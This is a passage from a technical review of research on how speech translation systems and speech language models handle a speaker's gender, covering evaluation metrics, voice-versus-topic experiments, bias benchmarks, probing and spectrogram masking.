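| SpeechCOMET (SONAR encoder) | Audio | 53.1 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| SpeechCOMET (large version) | Both | 54.6 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio | 38.0 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, further trained | Both | 8.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

The researchers built SpeechCOMET by adding a speech encoder to the design of COMETKiwi. They instructed Qwen2.5-Omni, a SpeechLLM, to score each translation.

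The two tools that read only transcripts scored between 52% and 62%, and the tools with access to audio did no better. COMETKiwi scored significantly above chance in all three languages, which is surprising because it has no access to the voice. The paper doesn't make clear whether the pairs include sentences whose words reveal the speaker's gender. If they do, a text tool could sometimes identify the correct translation from the words alone. The swapped translations may also read a little less naturally, because people made them by editing the originals. A tool that is wrong about four times in ten can't reliably check gender.

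The study didn't test xCOMET or MetricX, the metrics used for the FLEURS results. But like COMETKiwi, they score written text and have no access to the speaker's voice.

### Scores far below 50%

The test counts a pair as an error if a tool gives both translations the same score. This is why some of the results look much worse than guessing, as if the tools gave higher scores to translations with the wrong gender.

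If a tool gives equal scores to 86 out of 100 pairs and chooses correctly in 7 of the remaining 14, its accuracy is 7%, but it has no preference for the wrong gender. Most of its results are ties, and its other choices are no better than chance. Qwen2.5-Omni behaved similarly when it had only the transcript. Its accuracy was between 16% and 24%, but exactly 50% once the researchers excluded ties.

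The version with the lowest scores, 6% to 8%, agreed with human judges on general translation quality more closely than any other tool did. Ranking the tools by their accuracy on these pairs would therefore be misleading. Counting correct choices, wrong choices and ties separately would show what each tool does.

Ties also make it hard to tell whether better instructions help. The researchers tried telling Qwen2.5-Omni to listen for the speaker's gender and check that the translation matched. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 to 6.2 percentage points in all three languages when it had the audio, with or without a transcript, but fell when it had only a transcript. The researchers reported no consistent improvement across all their tests, which also covered intonation and emphasis. The gains on gender might mean that the model made some use of the voice, or only that it gave fewer tied scores.

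### Three proposed causes

*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* proposes three reasons why access to audio doesn't help.

Some speech encoders discard information about the speaker's gender. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict gender from the vectors that different tools produce. The classifiers worked well for the Whisper version of SpeechCOMET and for Qwen2.5-Omni, but for the SONAR version they did little or no better than always guessing the more common gender. SONAR's developers trained it to produce similar vectors for sentences with the same meaning. "I am a teacher" means the same in any voice, so this training does little to preserve differences between voices.

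Some tools' scores also depend little on the recording. The researchers replaced each recording with one of an unrelated sentence and measured how far the tool's correlation with human judgments fell. For the two audio-only versions of SpeechCOMET, the correlation was about 20 and 18 points out of 100 and fell by only 3.1 and 2.4, so their scores were based mostly on the translation alone. A version given both the recording and a transcript relied on the transcript. Its correlation fell by 1.4 points when the recording was mismatched and by 17.2 when the transcript was.

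This doesn't explain every failure. SpeechQE and the audio-only Qwen2.5-Omni lost more than 20 points when given the wrong recording. They evidently used the audio to check what the speaker had said, but not the speaker's gender.

The third proposed cause is the training data. The researchers trained their tools on 33,721 speech translations with human quality scores, and the voice changes which translation is right in very few of these. A tool can therefore learn to match the human scores without using the speaker's gender. This is the most plausible explanation for Qwen2.5-Omni, which had the information and used the recording. It is also the least directly tested of the three, because the researchers didn't train a tool on data with many such examples. Adding contrastive pairs like those in MuST-SHE to the training data, and testing on different speakers, would be a good way to check this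 explanation.

### If a tool prefers masculine forms

An accuracy near 50% can hide a bias toward masculine forms in a scoring tool, as it can in a translation system. Separate results for male and female speakers would show this bias, but the published figures combine the two groups.

Such a preference would distort the quality gap. If a tool deducted a point whenever a translation used a feminine form for the speaker, a system that got every speaker's gender right would lose points only on women's speech and appear to favour men. A system that used masculine forms for everyone would lose no points and show no gap, so a developer who chose the system with the smaller gap would choose the one that misgenders women.

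## Experiments that set the voice against the words

If a woman in a recorded talk says she works in a nursery and a system refers to her with feminine forms, it may have used her voice or a stereotype about her job. Researchers can separate the two by having a male and a female voice speak the same words, and by changing the topic while keeping each voice the same.

Statisticians call this a factorial design, because every voice appears with every kind of content. Liu and colleagues used one to test five speech models. Their recordings fall into six groups:

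| Content | Male voice | Female voice |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine stereotype | Agree | Clash |
| Neutral | Baseline | Baseline |
| Feminine stereotype | Clash | Agree |

If a model judges gender by voice, its answers should differ between the two columns and stay the same within each column. If it judges by topic, its answers should change from row to row.

### Building the recordings

The team started from occupations and activities with a documented gender skew. A language model wrote first-person passages about them in English, Spanish and Mandarin. The English passages were about 65 words long, and those in the other two languages had similar content. The wording could not reveal the speaker's gender, so the Spanish passages could not describe the speaker with words like "cansado" or "cansada" ("tired").

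Language models then rated how stereotyped the passages were, and the team kept the ten strongest of each kind in each language. A volunteer with near-native fluency in all three languages checked every passage. Ten neutral passages per language brought the total to 90 texts. One male and one female synthetic voice per language read them aloud, producing 180 recordings.

The team found no sign that the synthetic voices sounded more feminine when the topic was feminine. A combined measure of pitch, resonance and the scores of two gender classifiers showed no significant effect of topic in any language. One classifier's scores did vary with topic in Spanish, but the differences were less than a thousandth of the gap between the male and female voices and didn't follow the stereotypes.

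### Naming the speaker's gender

The five models all take in speech and answer in speech. Two are commercial, OpenAI's gpt-audio and Google's Gemini 2.5 Live, and three are open: GLM-4-Voice, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini. The team gave them five tasks:

- repeat the passage word for word
- reword it in the first person
- summarise it in one sentence, using "he" or "she" for the speaker
- translate it into English (Spanish and Mandarin passages only)
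- say in one word whether the speaker sounds male or female.

The prompt for the last task told the models to listen to the voice. The table shows the percentage of their answers that contradicted the voice's gender.

| Model | Voice and topic agree | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
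| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Across the three languages, the worst model, gpt-audio, misgendered the speaker in 90% of the recordings where voice and topic clashed, but in only 2% of those where they agreed. The other models made fewer mistakes on the clashing recordings. Each of those figures covers at most 20 recordings, so Gemini's 20% in English is about four mistakes.

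In Liu and colleagues' data, topic influenced all five models when the three languages are combined. But Kimi-Audio made no mistakes on clashing recordings in English or Spanish, so their conclusion that every model decides gender from the content and not the voice is too strong.

A model that ignored the voice and went entirely by topic would also get the recordings in the first column right, so the low error rates there are weaker evidence that the models could hear the speaker's gender than the team suggests. On the neutral passages, which are better evidence, gpt-audio was right 71% of the time and Gemini 97%, compared with 50% for guessing, so both could use the voice. GLM-4-Voice did little better than guessing.

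The researchers measured the effect of topic by how much it changed the odds of the answer "female", which are the probability p of that answer divided by 1 − p. With the voice held constant, each step in content, from masculine to neutral or from neutral to feminine, multiplied the odds by 21.9 for gpt-audio, 24.3 for Gemini, and between 1.7 and 3.4 for the open models. If a model would say "female" 9% of the time, multiplying the odds by 22 raises that to 69%.

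Gemini has a higher odds ratio than gpt-audio even though it misgendered far fewer speakers. Its error rate rose from 3% on neutral recordings to an average of about 42% on clashing ones, while gpt-audio's rose from 29% to 90%. The odds of a mistake rose a little over twentyfold for both models. The odds ratio measures how strongly topic affects a model, and the error rate is a better guide to how many people it misgenders.

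The results for summaries were similar. Half the voices in each group of passages were female, so a model that followed the voice would use "she" about half the time whatever the topic. Among summaries with a gendered pronoun, gpt-audio used "she" in 8% for masculine passages, 22% for neutral ones and 52% for feminine ones. For Step-Audio-2-mini, the figures were 26%, 58% and 86%. Kimi-Audio used "she" most of the time for all three types of passage. Gemini's Mandarin results are less certain because a separate transcription service wrote the characters for "he" and "she", which sound the same.

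### Why these are not translation error rates

The 90% and 2% figures come from asking a model to name the speaker's gender. In the translation task, the models translated only into English and kept the first person, so they rarely had to choose a gender. A sentence such as "I was tired" is the same for any speaker, and none of the translations contained a gendered pronoun for the speaker.

Reversing the direction would turn the experiment into a translation test. If the English passages included words such as "tired" and "teacher", a Spanish translation would need masculine or feminine forms, and comparing the six groups would show whether voice or topic determined which form was chosen.

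Results for translation could differ considerably from those for naming a speaker's gender. A model can choose "cansada", the feminine form of "tired", without having to state the speaker's gender, and Conti and colleagues found that translation models use the voice mainly through first-person words such as "I". The commercial models are also dated.

### Fixed output voices

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the topic changed how the models' own voices sounded, for example whether a model answered in a more feminine voice after hearing a passage about childcare. They compared the pitch, resonance and classifier scores of each answer with those of its input, and then compared clashing recordings with neutral ones. The average shift was −0.018 on a standardised scale, with a margin of 0.020 either way, so they found no reliable effect.

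The three open models could not have produced any other result, because they give every answer in a single built-in voice, whoever is speaking and whatever the topic. The test measures only the sound of the answers, so such a model could call every nurse "she" and every engineer "he" and still pass.

The two commercial models generate their voices, so drift was possible even though the team used one preset voice for each. The models showed significant shifts in 4 of 44 comparisons, but none recurred in another task or language, which is some evidence against drift.

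Anyone testing speech-to-speech translation should therefore first check whether the output voice can change. If it can't, they have to test the translated words. If the system copies the speaker's voice, they need to test both the voice and the words.

Tests of words can have a similar weakness. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can get a low bias score by giving everyone the same answer. The researchers gave 12 models recordings of male and female actors speaking the same sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average difference between answers to men and women was 14 when the models suggested hobbies, but about 2 when they assessed a job candidate. Most models rated nearly every candidate as moderately competent and suggested average pay.

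### Spoken multiple-choice tests

Many other tests of bias in speech models use multiple choice. In Spoken StereoSet, a synthetic voice says a short line and the model picks one of three continuations. In one example, a woman's voice says she has walked into her kitchen. The stereotypical continuation has her serving dinner, the anti-stereotypical one has her drinking a beer, and the third is irrelevant.

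Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, studied whether good behaviour on one such test carries over to another. They trained three SpeechLLMs to choose a particular kind of answer, such as the anti-stereotypical one, and then gave them a different test. Their second test, SAGE, is about occupations. For example, the model hears a voice say "I am going to be late", reads about a call between a nurse and a doctor, and must answer who was late.

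The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen2-Audio, chose anti-stereotypical answers before and after training to prefer them.

| Training → test | Female voices, before (%) | Female voices, after (%) | Male voices, before (%) | Male voices, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken StereoSet → Spoken StereoSet | 42.7 | 99.3 | 50.4 | 100.0 |
| SAGE → Spoken StereoSet | 42.7 | 41.3 | 50.4 | 59.3 |
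| Spoken StereoSet → SAGE | 23.3 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 53.3 |

The training worked almost perfectly on new items from Spoken StereoSet, the test that supplied the training items. On the other test, it had some effect for male voices and almost none for female voices. A developer who used only Spoken StereoSet would have wrongly concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Another model, LLaMA-Omni, learned from training on SAGE to answer that the person couldn't be determined. It then often answered "None of the above" on Spoken StereoSet, although that wasn't one of the choices, apparently because it had learned to decline the options.

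The team also tested four spoken requests, each made in twenty voices and calling for an answer of about 100 words: advice for a distressed worker, career advice, a decision about a promotion, and a bedtime story. Another language model scored the answers on qualities such as leadership and emotional support. Training on anti-stereotypical choices moved some scores in the intended direction, but others didn't change or moved the wrong way. The answers still suggested nursing jobs to some female voices and leadership roles to male voices.

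Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests predict bias in long answers poorly. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that training a model on one test's answers doesn't reliably change its behaviour elsewhere. The models may have learned only a rule for picking answers. Comparing the scores of many untrained models on both kinds of task would test the broader conclusion more directly.

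### The order of the options

Multiple-choice tests also introduce errors that have nothing to do with gender. *When Voice Matters* used 732 items from Spoken StereoSet to test Qwen2-Audio. With ordinary instructions, the model tended to avoid the first option regardless of its content, even when the options were labeled with numbers instead of letters. If the stereotypical answer came first more often than the others, the model would look less biased than it is.

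The avoidance was stronger with female voices. The difference was statistically significant but small, between 0.06 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). A second test of 60 items didn't show as strong an effect of position.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on spoken general-knowledge questions in English, Chinese and Korean. The order of the options affected the models' answers much more than the gender of the voice did, and it had more effect when the questions were spoken than when they were written.

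The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that the effect of option order can depend on the speaker's voice, as in Qwen2-Audio. Reversing the options lowered Gemini's accuracy for every combination of accent and voice, by an average of 3.5 percentage points for the female voice and 1.7 for the male voice. The test used only one voice of each gender, so the difference may come from those particular voices rather than their gender.

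Researchers can remove much of this problem by presenting every possible order and averaging the results. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight SpeechLLMs.

### Moving a text test into speech

Ambilduke and colleagues also checked Spoken StereoSet, which others had adapted from a written test, and kept only 242 of its 489 gender items. Some of the rejected items had flaws that recording them in better voices wouldn't fix. In one, a speaker getting ready for a company gala either puts on a dress and high heels or irons a suit. A model that chooses the dress for a woman may only have recognised that the voice is a woman's. Another item followed "I am very kind" with either baking and knitting or violent kickboxing. A model could reject the kickboxing because it doesn't fit the sentence.

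A converted test may still measure mainly the words. When Ambilduke and colleagues replaced the recordings with transcripts, the models' answers changed little. On average, speech increased stereotypical choices by 2.1 percentage points for female speakers and reduced them by 1.4 for male speakers. The models chose stereotypical answers more often when told the speaker's gender in writing. A balanced score on a spoken test may therefore mean that a model isn't using the voice, and stereotypes could appear once it does.

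WinoST uses a single speaker, so it can't show whether the voice matters. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) had 16 synthetic voices read each passage from a written bias test. LLaMA-Omni's bias scores differed between male and female voices by 4.0 percentage points on questions about gender identity and by 5.3 on those about socioeconomic status. Qwen2-Audio's differed by less than 1 point in ten of the 11 categories. The team had expected Qwen2-Audio to be more sensitive to the voice because of how its speech encoder was trained, so knowing a model's design doesn't remove the need to test it.

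Some differences in a system's output between voices are appropriate. *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025) separates questions where the speaker's gender is irrelevant, questions that invite stereotypes, and questions whose answers must depend on gender, for example for biological reasons. A translation test needs a similar separation, because the speaker's voice may be relevant to translating "I am a teacher" but should not affect the translation of "She is a doctor".

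Researchers can also drop the answer options. *Speak Your Mind* (2025) reuses 149 recordings from Spoken StereoSet but has the models continue them freely. Translation systems already write their own sentences, so the problems with the test items and with unvaried voices matter more for translation than the order of options.

### Accent and gender together

Varying gender alone can miss problems that affect only some women or some men. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used cloned voices with six English accents to ask three SpeechLLMs for advice. A language model then rated the helpfulness of the 2,880 answers from 1 to 5. Answers to women with Eastern European accents had the lowest average rating, 3.15, and answers to women with southern British accents had the highest, 3.62. For Eastern European accents, answers to men were rated 0.38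 points higher than answers to women, but for US and southern British accents, answers to women were rated higher.

Accent had no statistically significant effect on these ratings across all the answers, but it did when 18 people compared a sample of them. They judged the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents less helpful than those to US accents. But each combination of accent and gender used only one person's voice, so the cause could be something else about that voice or how the software cloned it. Almost all the low-rated answers came from two of the three models.

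### What synthetic voices leave untested

Liu and colleagues used male and female voices that were easy to tell apart. Many real voices, including those of some transgender people and children, are harder to identify as male or female. A model might rely more on the topic with these voices, so tests that use easily distinguished voices may understate the problem.

The team's choice of the most stereotyped passages probably has the opposite effect. On the less extreme recordings used by Ambilduke and colleagues, models asked to name the speaker's gender were right for 95% of female and 83% of male recordings on average. Most of those models were different, but the contrast suggests that gpt-audio's 90% error rate is closer to a worst case than to what ordinary speakers would experience.

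Voice cloning makes synthetic speech more varied but leaves some doubts about experiments that use it. Wei and colleagues repeated part of their study with voices cloned from three real speakers and got similar results for accent and option order, but they didn't report the same check for gender. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that software that converts one voice into another can also change rhythm and speaking rate.

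Researchers can avoid synthetic speech by having people read the same script. *VIBE* uses recordings of 48 men and 43 women, enough speakers to show whether a result depends on one unusual voice. Actors could read English passages about stereotyped topics for translation into Spanish, though they would still be reading prepared text.

Another option is to alter real recordings. Lin and colleagues describe a method that shifts pitch and resonance so that the speaker sounds like someone of the other gender. Using it on recorded talks would keep the original wording and hesitations. Listeners would have to confirm that the altered voices sound natural, since a model might otherwise respond to the distortion.

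## Studies of what happens inside the models

A system that translates a woman's "I was born in Mumbai" into Italian as the masculine "sono nato a Mumbai" may have lost all information about her voice before generating any text, or it may have kept that information and not used it. The first failure requires an encoder or adapter that preserves the information, and the second requires training that makes the system use it. To tell the two apart, researchers examine the vectors a model computes between the audio and the text.

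### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of the input from a model's internal vectors. Researchers run recordings through a trained model, save the vectors from one point inside it, and train the probe to predict the speaker's gender from them, without changing the model. If the probe does well on new speakers, the vectors at that point contain information about gender.

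Fucci and colleagues probed three direct systems. Two of them, SeamlessM4T v2 and ZeroSwot, have an adapter. The third is an encoder-decoder model from 2020 without an adapter, known as the Transformer after its network design.

A recording produces a long sequence of vectors, but the probe has to give a single answer, so it learns which vectors are most informative and classifies a weighted average of them. The team trained it on about 5,000 segments of TED talks, half by women and half by men, and tested it on the first-person sentences in MuST-SHE, whose speakers were not in the training data.

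The score depends heavily on the probe's design. On ZeroSwot's vectors before the adapter, this probe scored about 90 out of 100 on a general set of talks. A simpler probe that weighted every vector equally scored 76, and one that kept only the largest value in each position scored 54, little better than guessing. A low score therefore means that a particular probe found little information about gender, and a better probe might find more.

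The table shows the probe scores on the first-person sentences, averaged over translation into Spanish, French and Italian. It also shows the share of scorable words referring to the speaker that have the correct gender, and a general quality score from COMET, which compares translations with human references.

| System | Probe before adapter | Probe after adapter | Women's words correct (%) | Men's words correct (%) | Translation quality |
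|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95 (no adapter) | – | 79 | 92 | 75 |
| ZeroSwot | 90 | 61 | 51 | 75 | 84 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 68 | 54 | 14 | 90 | 80 |

(The paper's text gives the Transformer's average for men as 87.62%. Its table gives 92.25%, which matches the scores for the three languages.)

The two systems with adapters translate better overall but misgender women far more often. SeamlessM4T used masculine forms for about six in seven scorable words that referred to women.

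The SeamlessM4T probe labelled about 70% of the men as women after the adapter, while the translations used masculine forms for nearly everyone. The vectors contain very little information about gender, but they don't make women look like men, so the masculine forms must come mostly from the part of the system that generates the translation.

SeamlessM4T lost much of the information about the speaker's gender before its adapter. Fucci and colleagues suggest this is because its developers trained it on speech and text together.

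The adapters may not explain the whole difference in gender accuracy. The Transformer was trained on human translations of TED talks, whereas SeamlessM4T was also trained to imitate a text translator. In 2020 experiments by Gaido and colleagues, that kind of training strengthened the masculine default. Training one model with several kinds of adapter on the same data would separate the effect of the adapter from the effect of the training.

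### Nine points from three models

Fucci and colleagues report an R² of 0.99 between probe score and overall gender accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line based on the other can account for, so 0.99 is almost perfect. (The paper's tables give an R² of about 0.98. The plain correlation is 0.99.)

The figure is based on nine points, one for each combination of three models and three languages, and each model's three points lie close together. Within a single model, the relationship mostly disappears. For SeamlessM4T, the probe score rises from 51.7 in Spanish to 54.5 in French and 55.6 in Italian, while gender accuracy falls slightly, from 53.6% to 53.3% and 53.2%. The line is in effect fitted to three models, so any other property that ranks them in the same order could fit about as well.

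Even a correlation across hundreds of models wouldn't show that the models use the gender information a probe finds. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work test it more directly by erasing that information from the vectors and checking whether the translations change.

Their own data include many cases in which the Transformer encoded the speaker's gender but still produced the wrong form. Among women whose gender the probe identified correctly, the Transformer used masculine forms in 33 cases in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian. Among correctly identified men, it used feminine forms in four cases in Spanish, four in French and two in Italian. In one Spanish example, a woman says that others have formed her "as a democratic citizen and a bridge builder". The Transformer wrote the feminine "ciudadana" for "citizen" but the masculine "un constructor" for "builder".

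### Word frequencies in the training data

The system may have chosen "constructor" because it saw that form more often than "constructora" during training. Conti and colleagues tested this in a study published in November 2025 and presented at the LREC conference in May 2026. They used the same Transformer and newer models called Conformers, one for each target language. All the models were trained only on MuST-C, so the team could count how often each word form appeared in the training data.

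For words referring to the speaker in the Transformer's translations, the masculine form made up an average of 68% to 71% of each word's occurrences in the training data.

Of the Transformer's feminine outputs, 88% in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian were the rarer form of the word. The model therefore does not simply choose the more common form of each word, since it would then hardly ever produce the rarer one.

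It doesn't rule out a weaker influence of frequency, because the masculine form is more common for most of these words. Even a system that chose genders at random would mostly produce rarer forms when it chose the feminine.

Comparing the feminine outputs with the masculine ones is more informative. If the frequency of each word mattered much, words with a more common masculine form would make up a much larger share of the masculine outputs than of the feminine ones. The shares are close, at 91% of masculine outputs and 88% of feminine outputs in Spanish, 92% and 86% in French, and 94% and 92% in Italian. This supports the paper's conclusion that the models learned a general preference for the masculine more than a separate preference for each word. Adding feminine examples of a few occupations to the training data may therefore do little to reduce the bias for other occupations.

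### The decoder without the audio

To find out what the decoder would prefer without any sound, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's vectors with zeros. They then compared the probabilities of the two forms of each word:

Masculine preference = p(masculine) / (p(masculine) + p(feminine))

A value of 0.5 means no preference. The Transformer's decoder averaged 0.76 in Spanish, 0.81 in French and 0.73 in Italian, a stronger masculine preference than in its training data. It preferred the masculine on average even for words that the complete system translated as feminine, with values from 0.58 to 0.71.

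These values may understate the lean toward masculine forms, because the decoder could still use the earlier words of each translation, which the complete system had chosen using the audio. After the feminine "sono nata", for example, the feminine "cresciuta" becomes much more likely.

The audio often reversed the decoder's preference. In one recording a woman says "become", which in Italian is either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). The masculine form made up 57% of the two forms' occurrences in training, and the decoder alone gave it a preference of 0.85. With the audio, the Transformer gave the feminine form a preference of 0.99. Such reversals accounted for 70% to 78% of its feminine outputs, depending on the language, but 4% to 7% of its masculine ones.

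The Conformers' decoders were less biased, with an average masculine preference of about 0.64. Yet the complete Conformers got only 39% to 50% of women's words right, compared with 77% to 81% for the Transformer, because they relied more on the decoder's preference and less on the audio. The decoder's preference correlated with the complete system's at 0.62 to 0.65 for the Conformers and 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer.

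An earlier experiment tried to counteract the decoder's preference directly. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, trained two small language models on written sentences, one with feminine forms for the speaker and one with masculine forms. While the system translates, it scores each possible translation like this:

Score = log p(system) − a × log p(decoder alone) + b × log p(gendered model)

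The weights a and b control how much of the decoder's preference the formula removes and how much of the new model's preference it adds. The method works only if somebody supplies the speaker's gender, because that determines the language model to use.

Accuracy on women's words rose from 46–52% to 75–79%, with little change in overall translation quality. Much of that gain could come from the added gendered model, which favours the right gender whatever caused the original error. A version that added this model without removing the decoder's preference was less accurate in every language, which is better evidence that the decoder's preference causes some of the errors.

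The same study gives a rough measure of how much its basic system used the speaker's voice. On average across the three languages, the system produced feminine forms for about 49% of the scorable words when the speaker was a woman and 26% when the speaker was a man. The women and men spoke different sentences, so voice may not account for the whole difference.

### Masking parts of the sound

Conti and colleagues also looked for the parts of a recording that determine the gender of a word. They worked with spectrograms, which are images of sound that plot frequency against time and show higher energy as brighter areas.

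The method comes from Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*. A program divides the spectrogram into small regions, blanks out a random selection of them, and records how the probabilities of the feminine and masculine forms change. After many repetitions, each region gets a score for its effect on the choice:

Score = p(chosen) / (p(chosen) + p(other)) − p′(chosen) / (p′(chosen) + p′(other))

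Here p is the probability with the full recording and p′ the probability with regions masked. In an invented example, the full recording gives "diventata" a probability of 0.6 and "diventato" 0.2, so the feminine share is 0.75. If masking a region changes them to 0.3 and 0.3, the share falls to 0.5 and the score is 0.25. If masking another region changes them to 0.3 and 0.1, the share stays at 0.75 and the score is zero, because that region helps the system recognise the word "become" but doesn't affect the gender of the output.

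A simpler formula, common in research on text models, subtracts the change in one probability from the change in the other. It works badly when the system strongly favours one form, because the other form's probability is then too small to affect the result much. In French, the simpler formula produced almost the same maps as a method that ignores the alternative form, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.33 for the ratio formula.

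To check the maps, the researchers mask the highest-scoring regions and run the translation again. If the map is right, the system should write the same word in the other gender. In French, among words that the system still produced in either gender, masking the top 5% of the spectrogram switched more than 70% of the feminine ones to masculine. For masculine words, the share that switched never rose much above 30%, however much the researchers masked. *The Unheard Alternative* suggests that the system may default to the masculine when it finds no strong cue for the feminine, in which case the recording often contains no masculine cue to mask.

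In the later study, masking between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram changed the gender the Transformer chose in 41% of the Spanish cases, 47% of the French and 37% of the Italian. Conti and colleagues base their main conclusions about the audio on these cases because they are the only ones in which the highlighted sounds were confirmed to affect the choice. The remaining 53% to 63% are unexplained, though the system may have relied on the decoder's preference or on cues spread too widely for the masking to remove.

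The confirmed cases are also unrepresentative. Feminine words changed gender 52% to 67% of the time and masculine words only 19% to 25%, so about two-thirds of the confirmed cases are feminine. They therefore provide more evidence about how the Transformer produces "diventata" than about how it produces "diventato".

### The sound of "I"

For each case, Conti and colleagues found the English word whose sound most affected the gender in the translation. In cases where the gender changed, this word was a first-person word such as "I", "I'm" or "my" in 45% of the Spanish examples, 43% of the French and 54% of the Italian. Across all cases, the shares ranged from 33% to 42%.

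The true shares may be higher, because the software that matched words to stretches of audio was imprecise, and some of the other high-scoring words, such as "was" and "and", were often next to "I".

In "I became a student", the Transformer seems to link "became" to "I" and take the gender from the sound of "I", although every other word in the recording is in the same voice. A woman's "I" usually sounds different from a man's. The team compares this with the way text translators take a person's gender from "she" or "he".

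First-person words had the greatest effect much less often in the Conformers than in the Transformer, in 15% to 20% of the cases that changed gender. The Conformers also misgender women more often, so the link to "I" may help make the Transformer accurate, but two kinds of model are too few to confirm this. For the Italian Conformer, first-person words were no more common among the cases that changed gender than among all cases.

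The position of "I" may also contribute. Fucci and colleagues found that their probe relied mostly on the beginning of the Transformer's vector sequence, and English speakers often begin a sentence with "I". The system might be favouring early sounds as well as first-person words. Researchers could test this by comparing sentences that start with "I" to sentences where it comes late.

### Pitch and resonance

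Conti and colleagues found that the band from 350 to 2,500 hertz had the most influence on how speech translators recognise gender. This band contains the first two formants, which are resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another and also tend to be higher in women's voices. Earlier researchers had assumed that speech translators recognise gender by pitch, since women's voices are higher on average, but the band that contains the basic pitch of most voices, from 80 to 350 hertz, was less influential.

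The scores fit that explanation. They peaked at roughly 500–900 and 1,200–1,600 hertz for masculine words and higher, at 800–1,100 and 1,400–1,800 hertz, for feminine words. These ranges broadly match the formants of male and female English speakers.

Pitch may still matter, since the masked regions included part of the pitch band in 99.9% of the cases where the Transformer's output changed gender. A voice also produces overtones at multiples of its basic pitch, so some pitch information remains in the higher bands. The evidence supports the claim that the cues are spread across frequencies, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. Shifting a recording's pitch without changing its formants, then shifting the formants without changing the pitch, would measure the two effects separately.

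Changing only the pitch of a speaker's voice would therefore probably not hide their gender from a translation system, because the formants would still contain enough information for the system to use.

### The same sentences and the same Transformer

The probing and masking studies fit together well, but they aren't independent. Both use the same Transformer and the first-person sentences in MuST-SHE, and the research teams overlap. If the Transformer is unusual, the results of both studies might not hold for other models.

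The samples are also small. The masking study covers 355 to 440 of the Transformer's words per language, and fewer than half of those changed gender. The link to "I" might be weaker for a source language other than English, such as Japanese, whose speakers often leave the pronoun out.

The Transformer is also the weakest translator in the probing study, so few developers would choose it today. Conti and colleagues used it because it handles gender well and its training data are public. But only the comparison with word frequencies requires public training data. Probing requires a model's internal vectors, and masking requires only the probabilities it gives to words, so researchers could apply both methods to any recent system whose developer has released the model.

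### SpeechLLMs that keep the voice and ignore it

Unlike some SpeechLLMs, Qwen2-Audio retains information about the speaker's gender after its adapter, as Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) found by probing the model in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*. Their probes identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the 13th layer of the encoder onwards.

Researchers gave Qwen2-Audio recordings together with text that stated the wrong gender for the speaker, and the model followed the text rather than the audio about 95% of the time.

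Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, found a similar pattern for speaking style. They used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, such as whispering and laughing. A probe identified the style from Qwen2-Audio's vectors about 80% of the time, through to the last layer of the language model. When the researchers asked the model to describe the tone of voice, it was correct only 20% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

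Qwen2.5-Omni, a related model that also learned to produce speech, described the tone correctly 54% of the time, although the probe's accuracy had dropped to about 74% by the model's last layer. It described tone much more accurately than the other model, even though its probe accuracy was slightly lower. This is a good reason not to treat a probe score as a prediction of a model's behavior, despite the near-perfect correlation among the three translation systems.

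The adapter's design may explain why Qwen2-Audio keeps information that ZeroSwot loses. According to Koduru and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio's adapter applies a single linear transformation, which rearranges the information without removing it. ZeroSwot's adapter compresses the sequence and is trained to bring its output closer to the vectors of written text.

Banerjee and colleagues also showed that Qwen2-Audio can use the voice when the competing text has less influence. They blocked the words it generated from drawing on the false statement in the middle layers of the language model. In about 30 free-form descriptions, the share naming the wrong gender fell from 100% to 43%, and the share naming the right one rose from zero to 57%. In tests on emotional tone, strengthening the audio signal instead didn't help.

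Neither study of SpeechLLMs tested translation, where the conflict between words and voice is usually milder. "I am a teacher" is consistent with a woman's voice, so the voice has to outweigh only the model's own preference for the masculine. Running Qwen2-Audio on MuST-SHE would show whether the voice can do that. Since Qwen2-Audio's vectors clearly contain the speaker's gender, the adapter could not be the cause of a masculine default in that test.

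## What counts as correct when only the voice indicates gender

A system that follows the speaker's voice will usually choose the forms the speaker wants. But some women have deep voices, and Armani, writing in FBK's magazine, gives the example of a boy whose voice is still high-pitched and who needs masculine forms.

*Beyond the binary* (Sanchez, Ross and Markl, 2024), a critique of how speech research handles gender, treats gender as a social construct. Gender can mean a culture's expectations, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, non-binary or something else, or the right way to refer to that person. A voice is at best indirect evidence of any of these.

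A test needs an answer key, so its makers must decide when "sono nata", the feminine Italian for "I was born", is right. They could require a translation to match the speaker's declared gender, match the gender that listeners hear in the voice, follow a setting the user has chosen, or avoid gendered wording.

### Four standards

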